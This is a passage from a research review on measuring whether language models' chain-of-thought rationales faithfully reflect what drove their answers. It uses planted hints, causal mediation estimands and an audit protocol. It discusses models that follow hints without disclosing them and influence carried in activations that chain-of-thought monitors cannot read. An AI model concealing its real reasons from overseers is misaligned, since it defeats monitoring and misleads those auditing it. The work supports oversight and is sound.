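No measure was reliable. The filler-token test ranked 82 per cent of the fact-checking pairs correctly with Qwen but 28 per cent with Gemma, so with Gemma it usually ranked the unfaithful explanation higher. Paraphrasing was the most consistent, but never ranked more than 61 per cent of pairs correctly. On the multi-step questions, no measure did significantly better than guessing, though the standard error with 200 questions is about 3.5 points, so a small advantage could have gone undetected. Using larger models,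 up to 72 billion parameters, did not consistently improve the results.

Measures that give a yes-or-no result did far worse. A test that inserts a random word and checks whether the explanation mentions it ranked 0 per cent of pairs correctly on every task. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that continuous scores are more diagnostic, but the scoring rule exaggerates the difference. It counts a tie as a failure, and a yes-or-no measure will often give both explanations the same result. With half credit for ties, a measure that always tied would score 50 per cent instead of 0.

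### How much of the truth is known

These results depend on how well the edits worked. Zaman and Srivastava tested whether the edited model assigned a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to the other one. It nearly always did on fact-checking, but on analogies it did so less than half the time, perhaps because the edits contradicted well-known facts about capital cities. The highest score in the table, 94 per cent for CC-SHAP with Gemma, therefore comes from analogies, the task where the ground truth is least secure.

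They also repeated three tasks with MEMIT, a method that edits a model's weights. They report strong agreement with the main results, with a correlation of 0.91 across eight measures on fact-checking. But that correlation comes from two yes-or-no measures that scored near zero both times. Among the other six, the correlation is about −0.4. The score for filler tokens, for example, fell from 82 to 46 per cent. Six points are too few to establish a negative relationship, but they offer no evidence that the measures rank the same way under a different editing method.

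Another difficulty is that the edit determines the model's reason but not how that reason leads to the answer. When the prompt states that Rihanna is a researcher, the model can answer "No" from the prompt alone. Replacing an accurate explanation with dots may then leave the answer unchanged, in which case the filler-token test will give the explanation a low score. That score is correct as a measure of whether the text influenced the answer, but the benchmark counts it as an error because its criterion is whether the explanation names the right fact.

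To score a measure of mediation, researchers would need models in which the path of influence is known. They could build one by hiding the question when the model answers, so that all of the question's influence has to pass through the rationale, and another by hiding the rationale, so that none can. A good estimate of the natural direct effect should be zero in the first model and equal to the total effect in the second. Mixing the two models in known proportions would test the estimate at intermediate values.

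### Labels from human readers

Other benchmarks start from rationales that people have labelled. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether detection methods can tell if an individual rationale is faithful. Shen and colleagues compared eleven methods and found the task harder in knowledge-intensive fields and with more advanced models. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026), a re-analysis of the same benchmark, reports that a language-model judge scored about 0.68, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score measures agreement with people who read the rationales, so Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to judging faithfulness by reading applies to the labels too.

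*C2-Faith* (2026) damages rationales in known places so that it does not have to rely on opinion. It starts from 450 mathematical solutions in which human annotators had approved every step, then either replaces one step with one that does not follow or deletes between 10 and 70 per cent of the middle steps. Because the damage is known, the results can be used to check the accuracy of judges that look for gaps in logic. They do not show how the model that wrote the solution reached its answer.

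### From planted causes to ordinary answers

A measure that works on a planted cause may still fail on ordinary questions, because planted causes tend to be strong and simple, and the researcher knows what to look for. An ordinary answer can depend on dozens of weak influences that nobody has listed. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) similarly concludes that no single form of explanation or evaluation measure suffices for every task and application.

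The evidence so far supports this caution. Hase and Potts's training on planted hints did not carry over to ordinary related questions. Mohammad and colleagues tested existing detectors of unfaithfulness on nearly 15,000 rationales from eight models. Every detector lost at least 0.15 on the same 0.5-to-1 scale when moved to new subjects, models or languages. One fell from 0.77 to 0.48, about the level of guessing, when the language changed.

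They had expected such shifts to explain most of the detectors' inconsistent verdicts, but over 80 per cent of the inconsistency came from the random seed. Averaging verdicts over four seeds removed much of it and worked almost as well as a detector they had designed to withstand shifts. Averaging is an easy precaution, but it cannot correct a measure that consistently ranks the wrong explanation higher, as filler tokens did with Gemma.

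Failure on a planted cause is more informative than success, provided that the edit worked and the measure was meant to detect what the edit fixed. A measure that cannot identify the right reason from two candidates is unlikely to find it among dozens. Success justifies using the measure on similar questions with the same model. Applying it to legal advice, for example, would first require tests with causes planted in legal questions, including weak causes and causes that count against an option.

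## Choosing what to estimate

A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another because the tests estimate different quantities. To choose a quantity, researchers need to know which question it answers, what assumptions it requires, and whether they have enough access to the model to run the experiment. Causal inference offers two further candidates, interventional effects and separable effects, which statisticians developed partly because they distrusted the assumptions behind natural effects.

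### Drawing the mediator at random

A natural indirect effect depends on the mediator value that the same individual would have had under the other treatment. In 2014, VanderWeele, Vansteelandt and Robins proposed replacing that value with one drawn at random from similar individuals. *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (Miles, 2022) illustrates the idea with two HIV drug regimens, where the mediator is how reliably patients take their pills. A hypothetical experimenter would assign each patient a level of adherence drawn at random from the levels that similar patients reach on one of the regimens.

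For a planted hint, let G(x) be a mediator value drawn from a separate run under prompt x. The interventional direct and indirect effects are

IDE = E[Y(1, G(0))] − E[Y(0, G(0))]

IIE = E[Y(1, G(1))] − E[Y(1, G(0))]

*Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher* (2019) points out that these effects are defined first for subgroups with shared characteristics, whereas natural effects are defined first for individuals. For a language model, the subgroup is all runs on the same question, so the draw has to come from those runs.

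If the mediator is the whole rationale, the interventional effects equal the natural ones. The answer depends only on the prompt, the rationale and fresh noise, so it makes no difference whether the rationale is the one this run would have produced or a separate draw. The mediation formula therefore gives both kinds of effect, and a crossed experiment estimates both. In the four-number example, the IDE is 0.15 and the IIE is 0.45.

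The two kinds of effect differ when the mediator is a single step. In the earlier two-step example, the natural indirect effect through the second step depended on details of the sampler that no experiment on the text could reveal. The interventional effect is the same for both samplers. When the opening is hinted and the second step is copied from a separate hinted run, the opening and the step each lean towards option C with probability 2/3, so the model answers C with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. With a step copied from an unhinted run, the probability was 2/9, so the IIE is 4/9 − 2/9 = 2/9.

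However, copying breaks the link between the steps. An ordinary hinted run gives C with probability 2/3, not 4/9. As Chetty and Imai note, the interventional effects add up to the difference between two artificial conditions, and this difference need not equal the total effect.

Researchers who study patients accept this drawback when they have no better option. *Inverse probability weighting-based mediation analysis for microbiome data* uses interventional effects because the exposure changes a confounder of the mediator and the outcome, and natural effects generally can't be estimated in that case.

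Setting the mention, V, requires a further choice, because many texts share a verdict. A researcher could draw at random from the model's own hinted rationales with the chosen verdict. Suppose that, in 100 hinted runs, the model acknowledges the hint in 32 of the 80 that end in the hinted answer and in all 20 that don't. All 48 silent rationales then lead to the hinted answer. Without a hint there is nothing to acknowledge, so G(0) is always a silent verdict, and the IIE is 0.80 − 1.00 = −0.20. It is negative because the model always acknowledges the hint when it gives a different answer. The IIE can be estimated, but because it compares whole rationales, it doesn't show that adding an acknowledgment to a silent rationale would change the answer.

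### An indirect effect with no mediated cases

Miles objects that an interventional indirect effect can be non-zero even if the treatment never changes anyone's outcome through the mediator. This can happen when the treatment affects the mediator in some people and the mediator affects the outcome only in others.

Suppose a model starts half of its rationales carefully and half hastily, whether or not the prompt contains a hint. The mediator is the third step.

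| Opening | Third step favours C, no hint | Third step favours C, hint | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Careful** | In half of runs | In the same half | Follows the third step |
| **Hasty** | Never | Always | Another option, whatever the step |

The hint doesn't change the step after a careful opening, and the step doesn't change the answer after a hasty one, so the step doesn't mediate an effect of the hint in any run. The total effect is also zero. But over all runs, the step favours C 75 per cent of the time with the hint and 25 per cent without it. If a researcher inserts steps drawn at random from these two distributions, the model answers C in 0.5 × 0.75 = 37.5 per cent of runs with steps from the hinted distribution and 0.5 × 0.25 = 12.5 per cent with steps from the unhinted one. The IIE is the difference between these, 0.25.

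Miles shows that drawing steps separately for each kind of opening does not, in general, avoid this error if the treatment also changes the confounder. Here the confounder is the opening, which a hint will usually change. In Miles's counterexample, the effect can come arbitrarily close to 0.25 or −0.25 even though there are no mediated cases.

VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen argued in 2017 that this would happen only in "extremely unusual settings". Miles replies that ruling out such settings requires a further assumption, and that one natural version of it still allows the effect to have the wrong sign. Such settings may not be so unusual for language models, because a hint could easily change steps that the model doesn't use without changing the calculation that determines the answer.

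The objection is also weaker for language models because it relies on knowing how each run would have gone without the hint, which the token probabilities don't determine. A sampler with the same probabilities could pair the runs differently, so that every run with a careful opening under the hint would have had a hasty one without it. The natural indirect effect would then also be 0.25. For a single step, it therefore seems best to report the IIE as the effect of swapping in steps written under the other prompt, without claiming that it counts mediated cases.

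### Splitting the feature in two

The separable effects approach divides the treatment into components and does not intervene on the mediator. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (Robins, Richardson and Shpitser, 2020) develops this idea, which Robins and Richardson introduced in 2010. In its hypothetical example, nicotine causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and the other toxins in cigarettes do not affect blood pressure. People in the existing data were exposed to both components or neither. A nicotine-free cigarette would separate the components, and a trial of it could test a prediction made from the existing data. The trial would not need to set anyone's blood pressure or establish what a smoker's blood pressure would have been without smoking.

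A planted hint has two components of this kind, its presence while the model writes the rationale (X_R) and its presence when the model answers (X_Y). In ordinary use they are equal, but a researcher can set them separately with a transplant. The model writes its rationale with the hint in the prompt, and the researcher then deletes the hint and has the model answer from what remains. In the four-number example, the model then gives the hinted answer with probability 0.50, compared with 0.20 if the hint was never present. The separable indirect effect with X_Y = 0 is therefore 0.30, the same as the pure indirect effect.

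The number is the same, but the claim is weaker. It describes the result of an experiment that anyone who can prefill the model's response can run, and it does not depend on what the model would have written in a counterfactual world. Zaman and Srivastava ran this experiment with complete rationales, and Macar and colleagues ran a version in which the model continued reasoning after the hint was removed.

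*On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect, and interventional indirect* (Chen and Lin, 2025) shows that separable effects can also be non-zero when no case is mediated, if the components separate cleanly only on average. For example, nicotine might directly protect some hearts and harm others by the same amount. This problem doesn't arise with a transplanted rationale, because a deleted hint cannot directly affect any answer and a hint added after the rationale is complete cannot change its words.

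Separable effects are also useful for design. *Translating questions to estimands in randomized clinical trials with intercurrent events* (2021) recommends them for drug development because they describe modified treatments a company might make. A developer could similarly build a system that strips users' opinions from the prompt before the model answers. The 0.50 is the predicted rate at which that system would still give the hinted answer.

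Separating the hint for a single step is harder. A researcher can show the hint while the model writes that step and hide it otherwise, but the result includes every later change the step causes. Andrews and Didelez make the general point that separable effects don't isolate the path through one mediator when the treatment changes a confounder. They conclude that no approach is best in all cases.

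### Re-reading the text or masking the hint

A researcher can remove a hint before the model answers in two ways. One is to delete the hint and rerun the model on the remaining text, so that all activations are recomputed without it. The other is to leave the hint in place and mask attention from the answer's tokens to the hint's positions. The activations stored for the rationale are then still those computed with the hint in context.

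*CASE* masks the whole instruction rather than only a hint. It reports better accuracy and faithfulness with masking than with deletion.

Stored activations can greatly affect a model's accuracy even when the words are the same. *MEMENTO* (2026) trained models to reason in blocks, summarise each block, and continue with the earlier blocks masked. In one test, Qwen3-8B either kept the activations of its summaries or recomputed them without access to the blocks. It solved 66.1 per cent of problems from the 2024 AIME competition with the stored activations and 50.8 per cent with the recomputed ones. Some of the gap may exist because the model had trained with stored activations and not with recomputed ones. A block of reasoning also contains much more information than a one-line hint. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) found that even the activations of meaningless filler tokens carry information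 specific to the problem.

Lorup (2026), in *Counterfactual Likelihood Tests for Indirect Influence in Private Reasoning Channels*, measured whether private reasoning influences a reader that a mask prevents from seeing it. One role reasons privately and makes a public statement, and a second role can read only the statement. Lorup replaced the private reasoning with text of the same length from another sample, kept the public words fixed, and recalculated the probability of the second role's original continuation. In three versions of the model, the swap made the continuation noticeably less probable in 24 to 39 per cent of cases. When Lorup also stopped the public statement's positions from drawing on the private text, the effect was exactly zero in all 13,734 comparisons, as it should be if the influence passes through the activations of the public words.

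Masking and re-reading therefore estimate different effects. Suppose the model in the running example gives the hinted answer with probability 0.50 after re-reading and 0.62 after masking. The hint's effect is then 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30 through the words alone and 0.62 − 0.20 = 0.42 through the words and stored activations together. The additional 0.12 depends on information that a reader could not find in the text.

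*CASE* counts information in the stored activations as mediated by the chain of thought. This definition is reasonable for a system that will use the mask, but it is too broad for monitoring a model by reading its chain of thought, for which researchers should use re-reading.

Deleting a hint shifts the position of every later token, which can change the output by itself, as Lorup found when the replacement text had a different length. The remedy is again to replace the hint with a neutral sentence of the same length. With masking, any tokens between the rationale and the answer also need the mask, or they will pass the hint's information to the answer.

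### The candidates compared

| Quantity | Question | Main assumptions | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Silent share** | How often does the rationale omit the hint when the answer switches? | The judge is accurate | Visible rationales |
| **Bounds on causal recall** | How often does the rationale disclose a hint that changed the answer? | The judge is accurate; the prompts differ only in the hint | Visible rationales, repeated runs |
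| **Total effect** | Does the hint change the answer? | The prompts differ only in the hint | Answers |
| **Controlled direct effect** | Does the hint change the answer after this text? | Pasted text works like the model's own | Prefilling |
| **Natural effects, whole rationale** | How much of the hint's effect passes through the text? | As above, with fresh noise and fixed weights | Prefilling |
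| **Separable effects, re-reading** | What happens if the hint is present only for the rationale, or only for the answer? | Deleting the hint changes nothing else | Prefilling |
| **Separable effects, masking** | The same, with stored activations kept | The mask blocks every other route | Model weights |
| **Interventional effects, one step** | What happens if the step comes from a run under the other prompt? | The copied step makes sense in its new place | Prefilling |
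| **On-policy contrast** | Does the outcome depend on what this sentence expresses? | The model sometimes writes the alternatives; the sorting by meaning is accurate | Prefilling, many continuations |
| **Predictive gain** | Does the rationale help a reader anticipate the model? | The changed questions resemble those of interest | Visible rationales |

### Matching the quantity to the purpose

An auditor who wants to know whether a model discloses what influenced it should estimate the bounds on causal recall. The auditor can pool all the questions to calculate these bounds, without discarding those on which the hint seems to have no effect. The pooled bounds are valid, but they can be wider than bounds that use each question's own rates.

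To find influence that bypasses the text, a researcher should hold the rationale fixed and add the hint. The natural direct effect is only the average result, so opposite effects after different rationales could cancel out. A crossed experiment already provides the answer probabilities for each rationale under both prompts, so the researcher can report the whole distribution of controlled direct effects without further runs. This should include the effects for rationales written with the hint, since the model may use the hint differently after them.

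On-policy contrasts are the best way to test whether a particular part of the text affects the model's answer, because an unnatural edit can itself change how the model uses the text. The total indirect effect is better for the narrower question of whether a hint influences the answer through the text, because it compares rationales that the model wrote with and without that hint.

If people will use the rationale to predict the model's behaviour, a researcher should estimate predictive gain. The changed questions should match the ones those people will face.

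### A combined protocol

One experiment can supply most of these estimates because it can reuse the same rationales. The following design uses 500 questions. For each question, the researcher picks a wrong option that the model rarely chooses without a hint, then writes a hint and a neutral sentence of the same length to replace it in the control prompt.

| Part | Samples | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
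| **Ordinary runs** | 8 rationales per prompt for each question: 8,000 in all | Total effect |
| **Crossing** | Every rationale after both prompts: 16,000 answers | Direct and indirect effects, and the spread of controlled direct effects |
| **Judging** | All 8,000 rationales, with human checks on 200 | Mention rate, bounds on causal recall, false alarms |
| **Resampling** | One sentence in each of 100 hinted rationales, with 50 continuations that keep its meaning and 50 that don't: 10,000 in all | On-policy contrasts |
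| **Prediction** | One hinted rationale per question and four changed questions, one without the hint: 2,000 pairs | Predictive gain |
| **Masking (optional)** | The 4,000 hinted rationales, with the hint masked | Influence carried by stored activations |

The first three parts are the core. Crossing adds little compute, but resampling takes a lot, so a researcher with a small compute budget could leave resampling out unless the question is about particular sentences.

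The judge needs a clear rule for rationales that consider a hint and reject it. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) uses three labels for the hint: not mentioned, mentioned, and influential. The hint is "influential" only if at least one step uses it as a reason, and a rejected hint is labelled "mentioned". For causal recall, V should be 1 only for the influential label, but reporting all three would allow comparison with studies that use a looser standard.

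The researcher should also repeat some pairings without changing anything. Mahale recommends not reporting any effect smaller than the variation between these repeats. To compute confidence intervals, the researcher should resample whole questions. In the running example, the standard error of the total effect would be roughly 0.01 to 0.03 if the researcher sampled answers, depending on how much the questions differ.

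Applied to the four-number example, with acknowledgments in 40 per cent of hinted answers, the report would look like this:

| Quantity | Result |
|---|---|
| **Hinted answer, no hint in prompt** | 0.20 after an ordinary rationale, 0.50 after a hinted one |
| **Hinted answer, hint in prompt** | 0.35 after an ordinary rationale, 0.80 after a hinted one |
| **Total effect** | 0.60 |
| **Natural direct effect** | 0.15 |
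| **Total indirect effect** | 0.45 |
| **Pure indirect effect** | 0.30 |
| **Controlled direct effects after unhinted rationales** | 0 for firm rationales, 0.30 for inconclusive ones |
| **Mention rate among hinted answers** | 40% |
| **Causal recall** | Between 20% and 53% |
| **Predictive gain when the hint is removed** | 0.20, if the hint caused 75% of hinted answers and acknowledgments are as common among the rest |
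| **On-policy contrasts** | Not determined by these numbers |

The table does not give a single percentage for the mediated share of the effect, because that share depends on the direction of the comparison. *Cumulative Natural Direct and Indirect Effects for Causal Mediation Analysis* (Kawakami and Tian, 2026) gives an extreme case in which starting to smoke harms the heart entirely through blood pressure, while quitting helps it entirely through other routes. In the running example, the mediated share is 75 per cent for adding the hint and 50 per cent for removing it.

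The share can also exceed 100 per cent when the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs. Mahale gives an example with a direct effect of −0.10 and an indirect effect of 0.40, which makes the share 0.40/0.30, or 133 per cent. Researchers who report a share should give it for both directions, and only when the two effects have the same sign.

An auditor would conclude that the rationale fails to disclose the hint in at least 47 per cent of the answers that the hint caused. A developer would see that the text carries much of the hint's influence, and so would delete the hint before the model starts reasoning rather than immediately before it answers.

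### When the simple mention test is enough

The simple mention test has advantages over this protocol. With 500 questions, it needs only 1,000 runs and a judge. It works on closed models that show their reasoning but don't allow prefilling. If a provider shows only a summary, the test can still measure what the summary discloses, which may be all that users see. Researchers have also used versions of it since 2023, so it provides the longest record of how disclosure has changed.

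That record is useful only if the set-up stays the same. In Young's study, changing the judge alone moved the acknowledgment rate by more than ten percentage points. To compare models over time, researchers should keep the questions, hints and judge fixed, and re-score old rationales whenever they change the judge. They should also report the total effect and the share of all hinted runs in which the model silently follows the hint, because the silent share also depends on which answers switch.

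The mention test is enough when the question is about disclosure, human checks support the judge's verdicts, and the model almost never gives the hinted answer without the hint. The range for causal recall is then so narrow that more elaborate methods would add little. Open-ended questions can meet the third condition if the hint is an unusual wrong answer.

The test can also serve as a first screen. If a model often follows a hint without mentioning it, researchers have good reason to run the crossed experiment, or to ask the provider to run it if the model is closed. Without that experiment, they should report that the rationale left out the hint, not that the reasoning was post hoc or that the model ignored its reasoning.
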